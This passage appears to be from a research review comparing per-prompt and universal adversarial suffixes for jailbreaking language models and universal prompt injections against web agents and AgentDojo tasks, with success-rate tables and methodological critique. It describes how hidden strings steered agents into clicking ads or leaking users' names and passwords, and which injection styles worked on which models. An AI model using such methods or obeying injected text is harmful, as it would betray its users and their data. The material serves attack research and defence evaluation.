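The gap was wider on requests that came with a passage of context, where the per-prompt attack averaged 74.8% and the multi-prompt attack 59.2%. On standard requests the averages were 69.1% and 58.6%. A shared suffix may struggle when the text in front of it varies more, which would explain the wider gap, but the study didn't test this.

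On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this result is the reverse of Zou and colleagues'. One likely reason is the choice of requests. Mazeika and colleagues removed near-duplicates from AdvBench and counted only 58 distinct behaviours. If those 58 were equally common, 25 random training requests would cover about a third of them. Some are much more common than others, so a held-out request would have a near-duplicate among the training requests more than a third of the time.

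The judges also differed. Mazeika and colleagues tested several of them on random harmless paragraphs, none of which should count as a jailbreak. Their classifier labelled 98.0% of the paragraphs correctly, compared with 28.2% for the older AdvBench rule.

### A black-box search that samples each answer many times

Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, compared the two kinds of attack using QROA, a method that relies only on the model's responses. QROA randomly changes tokens in the best suffix so far, and a small neural network predicts which variants are worth trying on the real model. Each suffix has an unknown reward, which QROA estimates by using a classifier to score the model's responses for harmfulness. In the universal version, the reward is the average score over 20 instructions.

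Jawad and colleagues allowed the per-prompt attack up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 AdvBench instructions. They allowed the universal attack 20,000 queries in total and tested its suffix on 50 unseen instructions.

| Model | Per-prompt | Universal, training instructions | Universal, unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78% | 95% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 96% | 92% |
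| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 55% | 44% |

On GPT-4-Turbo, the universal attack's success rate fell from 90% on the training instructions to 68% on unseen ones. This 22-point fall was the largest, followed by a 19-point fall on Llama-2, which could be due to chance because there were only 20 training instructions.

On unseen instructions, the universal suffix matched or beat the per-prompt suffixes for all four models in the table. It used 20,000 queries, while the per-prompt attack could use up to 1.25 million. A plausible reason is that most suffixes fail completely on a hard instruction, so a per-prompt search gets scores near zero and has little to guide it. The universal search uses the average score over 20 instructions, which starts to rise as soon as a suffix works on the easiest of them.

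The measure of success is lenient, though. Jawad and colleagues sampled the models' answers and counted an instruction as broken if its suffix worked in at least 20% of about 30 tries. A suffix that works six times out of 30 therefore counts as much as one that works every time, and a 90% success rate could mean that a single query succeeds only 18% of the time.

It is also unclear whether they applied the same measure to both attacks. They label the universal rates with the 20% threshold but describe testing each unseen instruction with a single query. Neither 44% nor 96% of 20 instructions is a whole number.

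They repeated the test on three OpenAI models at temperature zero, where a model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the threshold hardly matters. The universal suffix's lead mostly disappeared. On GPT-4-Turbo it had led 68% to 48%, but at temperature zero both attacks scored 60%. The per-prompt attack scored 84% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, against 80% for the universal suffix, and 40% on GPT-4o-mini, against 42%.

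Another weakness is that the same classifier supplied the rewards during the search and scored the final responses. Mazeika and colleagues warn that this lets a method overfit to the classifier. Jawad and colleagues tried to guard against this by reviewing responses by hand and checking them with GPT-4o.

### Two gradient methods from 2025

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, replaced GCG's token swaps with a continuous search. Each position in the suffix holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If $x$ is the list of probabilities at one position and $F$ is the loss, each step multiplies the probabilities by a factor that depends on the gradient and rescales them to sum to 1:

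$$x \leftarrow \frac{x \odot \exp(-\eta \nabla F(x))}{z}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is the sum used for rescaling. This update is called exponentiated gradient descent. To get a suffix, the method takes the most probable token at each position. Biswas and colleagues proved that the basic method reaches a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth enough, though that point may not have the lowest loss. The proof doesn't cover the faster variant they used in their experiments.

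The study used the first 50 requests from each of four datasets. The per-prompt attack made a suffix for each request, and the universal attack made one suffix for each set of 50. The study tested the universal suffixes on the same requests used to make them, so it has no held-out test. A response counted as a success only if a Llama 3 classifier labeled it harmful and a second model also gave it a high enough harm score.

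*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) generates suffixes meant to read like ordinary text. It first optimizes a block of vectors that needn't correspond to any words in the model's embedding space. It then has the model put those vectors into words and tries the resulting text as a suffix. If the text fails, it becomes the starting point for another round.

In the per-prompt test, Li and colleagues attacked 200 AdvBench requests. They built the universal suffix using 10 requests and tested it on 200 others. A response counted as a success only if it contained no refusal phrases and included keywords from the request. They also ran the per-prompt and universal forms of GCG with the same suffix length.

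| Method | Model | Per-prompt | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Llama-2 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Vicuna | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Falcon | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Mistral | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | MPT | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| LARGO | Llama 2 7B | 42.0% | 22.0% |
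| LARGO | Llama 2 13B | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| LARGO | Phi-3 4B | 79.0% | 20.0% |
| GCG, run by Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 39.0% | 9.5% |
| GCG, run by Li and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| GCG, run by Li and colleagues | Phi-3 4B | 54.5% | 8.0% |

The per-prompt attack did better in every row except Vicuna under exponentiated gradient descent, where the universal attack led because of its results on JailbreakBench. The universal suffix worked on 30 of the 50 requests in that dataset, and the per-prompt suffixes worked on 15. On the other three datasets combined, the per-prompt suffixes were slightly ahead, with 48 successes out of 150 against 45. Biswas and colleagues describe their universal rates as comparable to the per-prompt ones, which is fair for Mistral but not for Falcon, where the universal rate was about half the per-prompt rate.

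LARGO's universal suffixes did worse than its per-prompt suffixes, even though they were chosen using the test requests. After each round, the method measures the current suffix's success rate on those requests, and if no suffix reaches a set threshold, it returns the one with the highest rate. The universal rates are therefore probably a little too high. However, the per-prompt attack could try up to 15 suffixes on each request and stop at the first that worked. Successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average, so many of them would have failed with only one try.

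The universal LARGO suffixes still worked better than suffixes Li and colleagues made by turning random vectors into text, which succeeded only 2.0% to 5.5% of the time. The universal GCG suffixes succeeded 5.5% to 9.5% of the time, not far above the random ones.

### Suffixes sampled without looking at the request

In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) asked whether a suffix needs to fit its request. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,686 successful GCG suffixes from a collection released by Ben-Tov and colleagues. This neural network learns to compress each suffix into a short list of numbers and rebuild the suffix from that list. Given random numbers instead, it generates new suffixes without using the request as input.

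They tested the suffixes on 100 held-out AdvBench requests. The training suffixes had been made for three other models, none of which was attacked in the test. SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% against GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate was more than double that of the best competing method with the same number of samples. On open models, SALSA succeeded about as often as the best optimization methods. Generating suffixes took 0.04 seconds per request, compared with 3.46 for the strongest rival generator.

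Rajput and Subramanyam drew many suffixes for each request and counted the request as broken if any of them worked, so these success rates are for a pool of suffixes rather than a single universal one. If an attacker tries 100 suffixes and each has an independent 0.6% chance of working, at least one will work about 45% of the time. A high score therefore shows that the pool covers many requests, though every suffix in it may be weak on its own.

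Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They prove that the average success rates of the generated and training suffixes differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is at least the share of generated suffixes that are not exact copies of training ones. If 95% of the generated suffixes are new, the bound allows the success rates to differ by 95 percentage points or more.

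SALSA's results are evidence that a suffix doesn't have to be written for its request. They don't isolate the effect of ignoring the request, because the main competing generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, takes the request as input but was also trained on suffixes made for a different model.

### What can reverse the result

Three of these studies ran both forms of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and their results are very different:

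| Study | Per-prompt | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, held-out AdvBench requests | 56% | 84% |
| Mazeika and colleagues, standard HarmBench requests | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 10 training and 200 test requests | 39.0% | 9.5% |

Biswas and colleagues also ran per-prompt GCG on this model. It succeeded on 6 of 50 AdvBench requests (12%) according to their two-part judge. The per-prompt rate thus ranges from 12% to 56%, and the universal rate varies even more.

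A stricter judge lowers both rates, but it reverses the result only if it rejects more of one attack's successes than the other's. Li and colleagues rescored their per-prompt results on Llama 2 7B with StrongREJECT, which uses GPT-4 to grade how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. LARGO's rate fell from 42.0% to 28.0% and GCG's from 39.0% to 25.5%. They didn't rescore the universal suffixes, so the gap under the stricter judge is unknown.

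The results also depend on the sample of requests. The multi-prompt attack was ahead on three models with HarmBench's 80 validation requests, but on only one with the test requests. On Vicuna 7B, it led by half a point on the validation requests and trailed by five points on the test requests.

The gap between the two kinds of suffix can depend on the per-prompt attack's query budget. QROA's per-prompt attack on Vicuna had a success rate of 50% with 5,000 queries per instruction and 84% with 30,000. The universal suffix reached 90% on unseen instructions, so the larger budget reduced its lead from 40 percentage points to 6.

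Rerunning the search from a new starting point might help even more. In Zou and colleagues' test, per-prompt GCG succeeded on 56% of requests with one run each. If every run had an independent 56% chance, two runs per request would succeed on 81% of requests and three on 91%, compared with 84% for the universal suffix. But failures tend to cluster on hard requests, so the true gain would be smaller.

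A good starting point can matter more than extra queries. On Llama-2, QROA's per-prompt success rate stayed at 24% when the budget rose from 25,000 queries to 30,000. Jawad and colleagues then started the search from suffixes that GCG had found for other instructions, and the rate rose to 82%. They also lengthened the suffix and changed the network that picks candidates, so the starting point may not account for the whole increase. The result still suggests that many of the earlier failures occurred because the search missed suffixes that worked.

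The inequality from the theory allows a firmer conclusion when the universal suffix has the higher success rate. If one suffix works on 84% of a set of requests, the best per-prompt suffixes must work on at least 84% of them too. If Zou and colleagues' two sets of 100 requests were about equally hard, their per-prompt search missed working suffixes for at least 28% of the requests.

Results are harder to interpret when the per-prompt attack does better. On Llama 2 70B, per-prompt GCG succeeded on 37.5% of HarmBench requests and multi-prompt GCG on 10.8%. There may be no single suffix that works on many more of those requests, or there may be one that the search failed to find.

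## Experiments that reuse a suffix made for one prompt

In these experiments, researchers run an ordinary per-prompt search on one request, then try the resulting suffix on other requests. Every suffix comes from the same kind of search with the same budget, so the researchers can measure how much a suffix's success depends on being used on its own request. This is harder to measure when per-prompt and universal suffixes come from separate searches, since the universal one may do badly only because its search was harder.

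The results form a grid with requests as rows and suffixes as columns. If suffixes work mostly on the requests they were made for, the successes lie along the diagonal. If one suffix works on most requests, successes fill most of its column, and if one request is easy to attack with any suffix, they fill most of its row.

### Fifty suffixes on fifty requests

Huang and colleagues built such grids from 50 AdvBench requests on five open models. They made the suffixes with GCG and judged the responses with Llama Guard 2. They also kept each model's system prompt, which made the attacks noticeably harder.

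On Llama-2, suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for (the individual rate), while the best suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests (the best universal rate). On Llama-3, the individual rate was 2% (one request) and the best universal rate was 18% (nine requests).

The numbers for the other three models need some care, because two tables in the paper disagree about them. The tables agree if the main one has its columns for Vicuna and the two Mistral models in the wrong order, and the rates quoted in the paper's text also fit this reading. With the columns reordered, the results are:

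| Model | Individual | Best universal | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% | 16 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 92% | 100% | 8 |
| Mistral 0.2 | 78% | 80% | 2 |

The best universal suffix outperforms the per-prompt search on all five models, but only slightly on the two Mistral models, where the per-prompt search already worked on most requests. The lead on Llama-2 is less certain because the second table lists an individual rate of 54% for that model, perhaps from a different run, which would reduce the lead to 34 points.

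Other search methods showed the same pattern when their individual suffixes had some success. With AutoDAN-Zhu, another gradient-based attack, the success rate on Vicuna rose from 6% for individual suffixes to 18% for the best universal one. AutoDAN-Liu, which uses a genetic algorithm, scored 0% on Llama-2 with both individual and universal suffixes.

A suffix's success on the request it was made for imperfectly predicted its success on others. On Llama-3, the suffix that worked on 18% of requests had failed on its own. On Llama-2, the best suffix that had failed on its own request worked on 44% of the 50 requests.

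### How much comes from picking the winner

Luck explains only part of the best universal suffix's lead. If all 50 suffixes were equally good, each with a 34% chance of working on any request, the luckiest would score about 49%. If each had a 2% chance, the luckiest would score 7% or 8%. The observed rates of 88% and 18% are far higher, so some suffixes are much better than others.

Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they tried the winning Llama-2 suffix on 50 new requests from a separate toxicity dataset. It succeeded on 40 of them (80%) instead of 44, a difference small enough to be chance. They didn't make per-prompt suffixes for the new requests, so the test can't show how large the lead is there. They also report the test only for the Llama-2 suffix, so there is no similar check on the 18% for Llama-3.

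A suffix can score higher or lower on new requests than on the ones used to make it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* ran a multi-prompt search on 22 requests from different categories and tested the resulting suffix on 22 new ones. On the new requests, the number of successes fell from 10 to 7 on Gemma-2-2B, rose from 10 to 13 on Qwen3-1.7B, and stayed at 8 on Llama-3.2-3B. The total across the three models was 28 of 66 for both sets. With so few requests, a change of three is weak evidence about overfitting.

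Huang and colleagues also claim that even the average universal rate was higher than the individual rate, so a randomly chosen suffix would do better than the one made for the request. Choosing the best suffix can't explain this. It would be very odd, because the individual rate counts every suffix once and every request once, so strong suffixes and easy requests have the same weight in both rates. The average universal rate can be higher only if suffixes tend to do worse on their own requests than on others.

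Other numbers in the paper make this claim doubtful. In an appendix table, each suffix succeeds on average 1.4 times on Llama-2 and 24.6 times on Mistral 0.1. If these are out of 50 requests, as they appear to be, the rates are about 3% and 49%, compared with individual rates of 54% and 92% in the same table.

The means seem to cover suffixes made on all five models, and suffixes made on other models rarely work on Llama-2, so they aren't quite the average universal rate. But if the pool contains 250 suffixes, the 50 made on Llama-2 would average only about 14% on that model even if they accounted for every success on it. The evidence that the best reused suffix beats individual suffixes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the average one does.

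### Three explanations and their tests

The best universal suffix came from the same pool as the individual ones but outperformed them, so the per-prompt searches missed suffixes that worked. Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons for this.

First, GCG's results vary a lot from run to run. Restarting the search from ten random seeds produced suffixes for the same request that differed widely in how many other requests they worked on. With 50 suffixes to choose from, the attacker can pick one from a lucky run. An attacker who makes a separate suffix for each request gets only one run per request and has to use the result.

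Their second explanation is that some requests produce better suffixes than others. To test it, they took the five requests that had produced the most universal suffixes in one run on Llama-2 and the five that had produced the least universal, and compared suffixes made for these requests over ten runs. The top five still did better, and the difference was statistically significant, which suggests that their lead in the original run wasn't just luck.

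This would be hard for an attacker to exploit, though. The ranking of the source requests changed considerably between seeds, so one run is a poor guide to which request to use in the next. The easiest requests to break varied less between seeds and were largely the same for individual and universal attacks.

The third explanation is that the objective is badly conditioned, so its shape leads the search into poor solutions. Optimizing for a similar request might then find a better suffix than optimizing for the intended one. Huang and colleagues compare this to gradient obfuscation, in which a classifier appears robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. If an average suffix does beat the individual ones, only this explanation of the three could account for it.

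They tested this by changing the objective. The new objective penalizes the model's internal refusal signal and replaces the standard target opening with an answer the model gave after they removed that signal. The individual rate on Llama-3 rose from 2% to 58%. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which raised the rate to 50% even with the standard opening. GCG had therefore missed working suffixes for more than half of the requests.

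But the test doesn't show what was wrong with the old objective. The search may have failed to find suffixes with a low loss, or it may have found them and they didn't work. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, found evidence of the second problem. They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 candidate suffixes every 25 steps and measured the success rate of each. The suffix with the lowest loss wasn't the most successful, either over the whole run or among the last 50 candidates. The result for the last 50 held with both of the judges they used.

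Zhou and colleagues blame the loss function for averaging over the tokens of the target opening. The first token largely decides whether the model agrees or refuses, but it has the same weight as every other token. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of 5% and each later token 95%, for an average loss of about 0.35. Another gives every token a probability of 60%, for an average loss of about 0.51. The search selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, even though the model would start with "Sure" only 5% of the time, compared with 60% for the second.

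A per-prompt search may be especially prone to this mistake. The later tokens of its target repeat the request, so the search can lower the loss by making those words more likely without making the model more likely to answer. A search over many requests can't lower the loss as much this way, because the words differ between targets.

### How widely single-prompt suffixes vary

Fifty suffixes are enough to find a strong one but give only a rough estimate of how common strong ones are. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single AdvBench request. They tested each suffix on 741 harmful instructions from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, nearly 900,000 prompts in total.

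Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions (at least 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix picked at random will therefore usually be weak, but an attacker who can test many may find one that works on hundreds of instructions. None of the 1,200 suffixes came close to the 88% that Huang and colleagues measured on Llama-2, but that experiment used a different model, judge and set of requests.

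The universality of a typical suffix also varies between models. In a smaller experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues made suffixes for ten randomly chosen requests and repeated the search with three seeds. The average universality score was 11% on Gemma2-2B, 2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

They then compared these suffixes with one optimized on all ten requests at once, which takes about as much computation as making the ten separately. On Gemma2, none of the single-request suffixes beat the joint suffix with any of the three seeds. On Llama-3.1, at least one beat it with two of the three seeds. On Qwen2.5, at least one beat it with all three seeds, and about a third of the single-request suffixes did better than the joint one. Making several single-request suffixes and keeping the best can therefore compete with optimizing one suffix on several requests. But the attacker first has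 to test the suffixes to find the best one, and the comparison of computation leaves out that extra work.

A larger set of suffixes is also more likely to contain a strong one. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of the suffixes they made are strongly universal and transferable. If the share were exactly 10%, a set of ten suffixes would contain at least one strong suffix about 65% of the time, and a set of 50 would almost always contain one.

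### Does a longer search overfit to its prompt?

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnchorRep* that a suffix can get worse on other requests as it gets better at producing one target opening. Their paper proposes a defence against suffixes made on other models, but they also test reuse across requests in an appendix. They took 15 GCG suffixes made on five models and tried each on 29 requests it wasn't made for. On Mistral-7B, the suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time.

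The suffixes did not appear to work better on the topic they were made for. Those made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests and 79% of requests about other illegal acts.

The evidence for overfitting is that suffixes with a higher final loss worked better on other requests. Suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more, which would normally count as failed searches, succeeded on 71.3% of the other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that a long search fits the suffix to the exact words of its source request, while a less complete search leaves it effective on a broader range of requests.

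This comparison uses very few suffixes. The percentages are consistent with three high-loss suffixes that succeeded in 62 of 87 attempts and 12 low-loss ones that succeeded in 161 of 348. One of the three high-loss suffixes worked on 27 of its 29 requests, and the other two averaged about 60%. The losses also may not be comparable, because the suffixes came from different models. Even a good suffix can have a high loss on a model that is very unlikely to produce the target opening.

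A second experiment in the same appendix is a better test. Wertheizer and colleagues made suffixes for ten requests on Mistral-7B, stopped the search at six different points and tried each suffix on eight other requests:

| Search steps | Average loss | Success on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% |
| 25 | 2.40 | 31.2% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% |
| 200 | 1.38 | 33.8% |
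| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% |

As the loss fell, success on other requests rose slightly, from 24 of 80 attempts to 29 of 80, which could easily be chance. It should have fallen if longer searches overfitted. The extra 490 steps seem to have helped little with other requests, but there is no sign that they did any harm.

These reused suffixes also did much worse than suffixes made for each request. In the paper's main evaluation, GCG suffixes made on Mistral-7B succeeded on 77% of the 100 requests they were made for, compared with 36.2% for the reused suffixes after the same number of steps. The two tests used different sets of requests, so the comparison is approximate, but the result is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues claim for the average suffix.

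### What Mistral does without a suffix

The 30% success rate after ten steps may not show a universal effect, because Mistral-7B may answer some of these requests when any odd text follows them, or even when nothing does. GCG changes one token per step, so if these suffixes had the paper's usual 20 tokens, at least half of each was still the string the search started from. Wertheizer and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that a universal effect appears almost immediately.

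Checking this would require the success rate on the same eight requests with no suffix and with the starting string. The appendix gives neither, and the closest numbers elsewhere in the paper support different conclusions. A strict manual review found that undefended Mistral gave harmful answers to 5% of 100 other requests in plain English, which suggests that the baseline is low. But GCG suffixes made on 19 other models, each used on the request it was made for, succeeded on 23% to 47% of requests according to the automatic judge, so 30% is ordinary for a suffix that nobody optimized against Mistral.

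The results by topic are another reason for caution. Suffixes from four of the five source categories succeeded on every misinformation request they were tried on. This may be because the suffixes were very effective, or because Mistral would have written misinformation without them.

The defence cut the success rate of the 15 reused suffixes from 51.3% to 1.8%, even though its training used no adversarial suffixes. This doesn't settle the question, because the rate would also have fallen if Mistral had already been answering requests without a suffix and the defence had taught it to refuse them.

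*FlipJev* includes the kind of control missing here. It attacks a model that gives verdicts on documents, using a search that aimed for universal suffixes from the start. The suffixes changed the verdict on 114 of 264 held-out documents, while adding a neutral note or leaving the documents unaltered changed none. On a separate set of 30 emails, the search's starting text changed two verdicts and the finished suffix changed 14. These controls show that most of the effect comes from the search.

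A high baseline is less of a concern for the other models that Wertheizer and colleagues tested, because so few attacks on them succeeded. Reused suffixes worked on 5.3% of requests to Qwen-1.5-14B and on fewer than 1% of requests to Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Wertheizer and colleagues call the last two models immune and conclude that universal suffixes result from weak safety training.

That conclusion goes too far for Vicuna. In another test, Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG directly on Vicuna and succeeded on 86% of requests, and Huang and colleagues found a single suffix that worked on most of their requests. If the 15 reused suffixes were spread evenly over the five source models, only three came from Vicuna. If one in ten such suffixes were strong, all three would still be weak about 73% of the time. The low rates do show that Mistral's 51.3% can't be assumed for other models, but 15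 suffixes are too few to rule out a rare one that works widely on Vicuna or Llama-3.

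## Experiments with injected text when the task and document are unknown

Universality matters most for injected text, because the attacker can't tell in what situation a model will read it. One email may reach a thousand people, and their agents may open it while summarizing an inbox, looking for an invoice or drafting a reply. The attacker also can't see what else each agent has read or where the email will appear within that text.

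The position of the injected text can also change how often an attack succeeds, and no single position is best for every model and task. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a test with long documents, injections in a code review task succeeded 53% of the time at the front of the document and 87% at the end. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of text that plants false memories in agents, found that injections on Kimi-K2.6 did much better inside the document than in front of it, especially in the early and middle parts, while position made only a modest difference on GPT-5.5.

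Attackers can choose where to put the text within their own page or email, but not when the agent reads it. The timing may matter less. In 1,440 tests, *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that success varied little with the order in which the agent read its material. The source that held the text, such as a file, and the text's position within it seemed to matter more.

### Unknown instructions and unknown pages

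Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested two of these unknowns separately. They attacked a web agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used GCG to optimize a string hidden in a page's code so that the agent would take one chosen action, such as clicking on an advertisement. When they fixed both the page and the user's instruction, the search consistently found a string that worked.

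They then kept the page fixed and varied the instruction. For each of five websites, they optimized one string on 25 instructions and tested it on 200 new ones. Each string worked on at least 83% of the new instructions. The failures included very specific instructions with one obvious action, such as clicking a named link, where the model was probably already nearly certain what to do.

Johnson and colleagues optimized one string on the login pages of eight websites to make the agent send the user's name and password to an attacker. The agent leaked information on seven of those pages. The string worked less often on 11 new login pages, where it got both the name and the password three times and at least one of them six times.

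A string that works for nearly any request on one page can still depend on that page. The results don't prove that pages are harder to generalize over than instructions, because the second search had eight training examples instead of 25 and the agent had to copy out login details instead of making a fixed click.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, appended a fixed suffix to ordinary, harmless prompts on almost any topic. They counted a success only if the model replied with one exact sentence the attacker had chosen, such as a false security warning. Their test is easier than a real injection in one way, because the suffix always comes at the end of the user's message.

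On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes that GCG made for a single prompt worked on only 0.84% of 1,000 test prompts, averaged over ten target sentences. A suffix optimized on 50 prompts with Huang, Wang and colleagues' method worked on 93.4%.

Single-prompt jailbreak suffixes often carry over much better than this. A likely reason is that they only have to make the model comply with a request, which then determines the answer, while a hijacking suffix has to make the model drop the request and write an unrelated sentence. Requiring an exact match is also stricter than using a classifier to judge whether an answer is harmful.

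Suffixes worked on far more test prompts when the training prompts were varied. For one target sentence, a suffix trained on 50 prompts chosen to differ in meaning worked on 92.6% of the test prompts, compared with an average of 84% for random selections. A suffix trained on 50 rewordings of a single question about staying healthy worked on 5%. With varied prompts, the success rate rose from 46% for 10 training prompts to 75% for 20, but using more than 50 brought no further gain.

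An earlier method that used all 50 prompts from the first step averaged 54%. It failed completely on three of the ten target sentences, even though universal suffixes existed for them. The newer method found suffixes for those three that worked on 83% to 97% of the test prompts. It starts with one prompt and adds others as the suffix succeeds, much like the method of Zou and colleagues. This also saves time, since a step with all 50 prompts takes about 42 times as long as a step with one.

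Standard searches can miss universal suffixes on defended models too. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used privileged access, which outside attackers lack, to find a suffix that worked on 75.3% of held-out prompts against a Llama-3 model trained to resist injections. The suffix found by standard GCG worked on none.

### One injection for many agent tasks

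To compare single-task and universal injections in AgentDojo, Hofer and colleagues paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of its four domains, giving 80 pairs. Each single-task search used one pair. The universal search trained on 18 pairs, from three user tasks and two goals in each domain except travel booking.

The experiments used GCG and TAP. In TAP, a language model called the attacker model writes the injections, a second model scores how far the agent complied with each one, and the attacker model revises the most promising ones. In the universal version, the attacker model writes reusable text that can surround any goal, and it receives the average results over the training pairs.

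AgentDojo's code checked the outcomes, and these are the average success rates over the 80 pairs:

| Search | Target model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, GPT-5 as attacker | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini as attacker | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| TAP, GPT-5 as attacker | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |

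The universal attack is ahead by about one point or less with GCG or with GPT-5 as the attacker. These results are best treated as ties, because one lucky or unlucky run could move a universal rate by several points. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times, so a universal rate is based on only four injections, each tried on all 80 pairs, while a single-task rate is based on 320. Some of the 80 pairs also share a user task or a goal with the training pairs, which may help the universal injections a little.

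A tie is still surprising, because the single-task search targeted the exact situation and the universal search didn't. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimizing over many tasks helps a search escape poor solutions. The single-task searches also seem to have been weak. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based choice of tokens with random proposals, its success rate in two domains was about 33%, compared with 25% for the standard version. GCG's gradients therefore helped little here, and 23.0% is probably far below what the best single-task strings could achieve.

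TAP's judge may have weakened the single-task attacks in another way. The search stops once the judge's score passes a threshold, and the judge gives many false positives, any one of which can end a single-task search at an injection that doesn't work. A universal search stops only when most of its 18 training pairs have passed the threshold, so one false positive is less likely to end it early.

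### How much depends on the attacker model

The GPT-5-mini rows are the clearest evidence that universal injections are harder to write. Replacing GPT-5 with this weaker attacker lowered the single-task rate on Qwen by about a fifth and the universal rate by about three quarters. With GPT-5 as the target, the single-task rate fell by more than a third and the universal rate by more than nine tenths.

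In terms of the earlier worked example, a weaker attacker model seems somewhat less likely to find the specialist for a prompt and far less likely to find the generalist. Hofer and colleagues explain that the weaker model settles on text that suits individual tasks, while the stronger one finds patterns that work across them. The tie between the two attacks with GPT-5 therefore depends on a very capable attacker model.

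GPT-5-mini's refusals to write attacks complicate this explanation. About 23% of its searches still ended with a refusal or an empty injection after changes meant to prevent this. Each target had only four universal runs, so a single refusal would cut the universal rate by about a quarter. The whole drop on Qwen would require about three refusals in four runs, and a similar drop occurred on GPT-5, so refusals probably account for only part of the decline.

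Skill matters more against stronger targets, perhaps because the injections that work on them have to fit their surroundings, which a universal attacker knows little about. On Qwen, generic text that claimed authority over the agent often worked on the first attempt, whatever the user's task was. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content for the task, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the attacker's action as a step that the user's request required.

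Training can also make an attacker model more capable. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attacker models on a different benchmark, starting with an easy target and moving on to harder ones. It then tested them in AgentDojo against two GPT-5.6 models. The trained attackers succeeded in all four domains, while the untrained attacker scored 0% in each. The ability to write injections carried over between benchmarks, which is different from having one fixed string that works everywhere. But based on the evidence from GPT-5-mini, an attacker that writes better injections should help universal attacks most.

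### Coverage, new domains and cost

On GPT-5, the single-task and universal attacks had nearly equal average success rates (4.5% and 4.7%), but the universal attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs (24 of 80) and the single-task attacks on only about 14% (11 of 80). Dividing the average rates by these shares gives a rough success rate on the pairs that each kind of attack breached at least once, which is about one in three for single-task attacks and one in six for universal attacks.

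The wider coverage suits an attacker who sends the same email to many people, because each recipient is another attempt and the injection doesn't need to work reliably on any one task. An attacker with one target and one chance would prefer the more reliable single-task attack, but would need to know the task.

On Qwen, universal TAP worked almost as well in the held-out travel domain as on the tasks it had trained on, while universal GCG's performance dropped much more. On GPT-5, universal TAP did as well or better on new combinations of tasks within the three training domains, but it never succeeded in travel.

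The injections' failure on all 20 travel pairs is unlikely to be chance. They breached 24 of the other 60 pairs (40%), and at that rate they would have breached about eight of the travel pairs. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the injections had overfit to the training domains. Travel may also be harder to attack, since bare commands almost never worked there on Qwen. Single-task attacks on GPT-5 in travel would help separate the two explanations, because those attacks don't need to generalize.

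A universal injection takes longer to find than a single-task one, but the attacker needs fewer of them. One universal GCG run took about 21.9 hours on a single H200, a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 1.5 hours for a single-task run. A universal TAP run took 2.4 hours and a single-task TAP run 0.6. Single-task GCG would need about 480 hours to cover all 80 pairs with four runs each, and universal GCG about 88. For TAP, the totals would be 192 hours and just under ten. The universal attacks matched the single-task ones with much less total computation.

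### Strings learned by trial and error

Searches for injected text often get little useful feedback because almost every string they try fails. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) address this by using reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write suffixes. Another model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so the small model can learn even when both fail.

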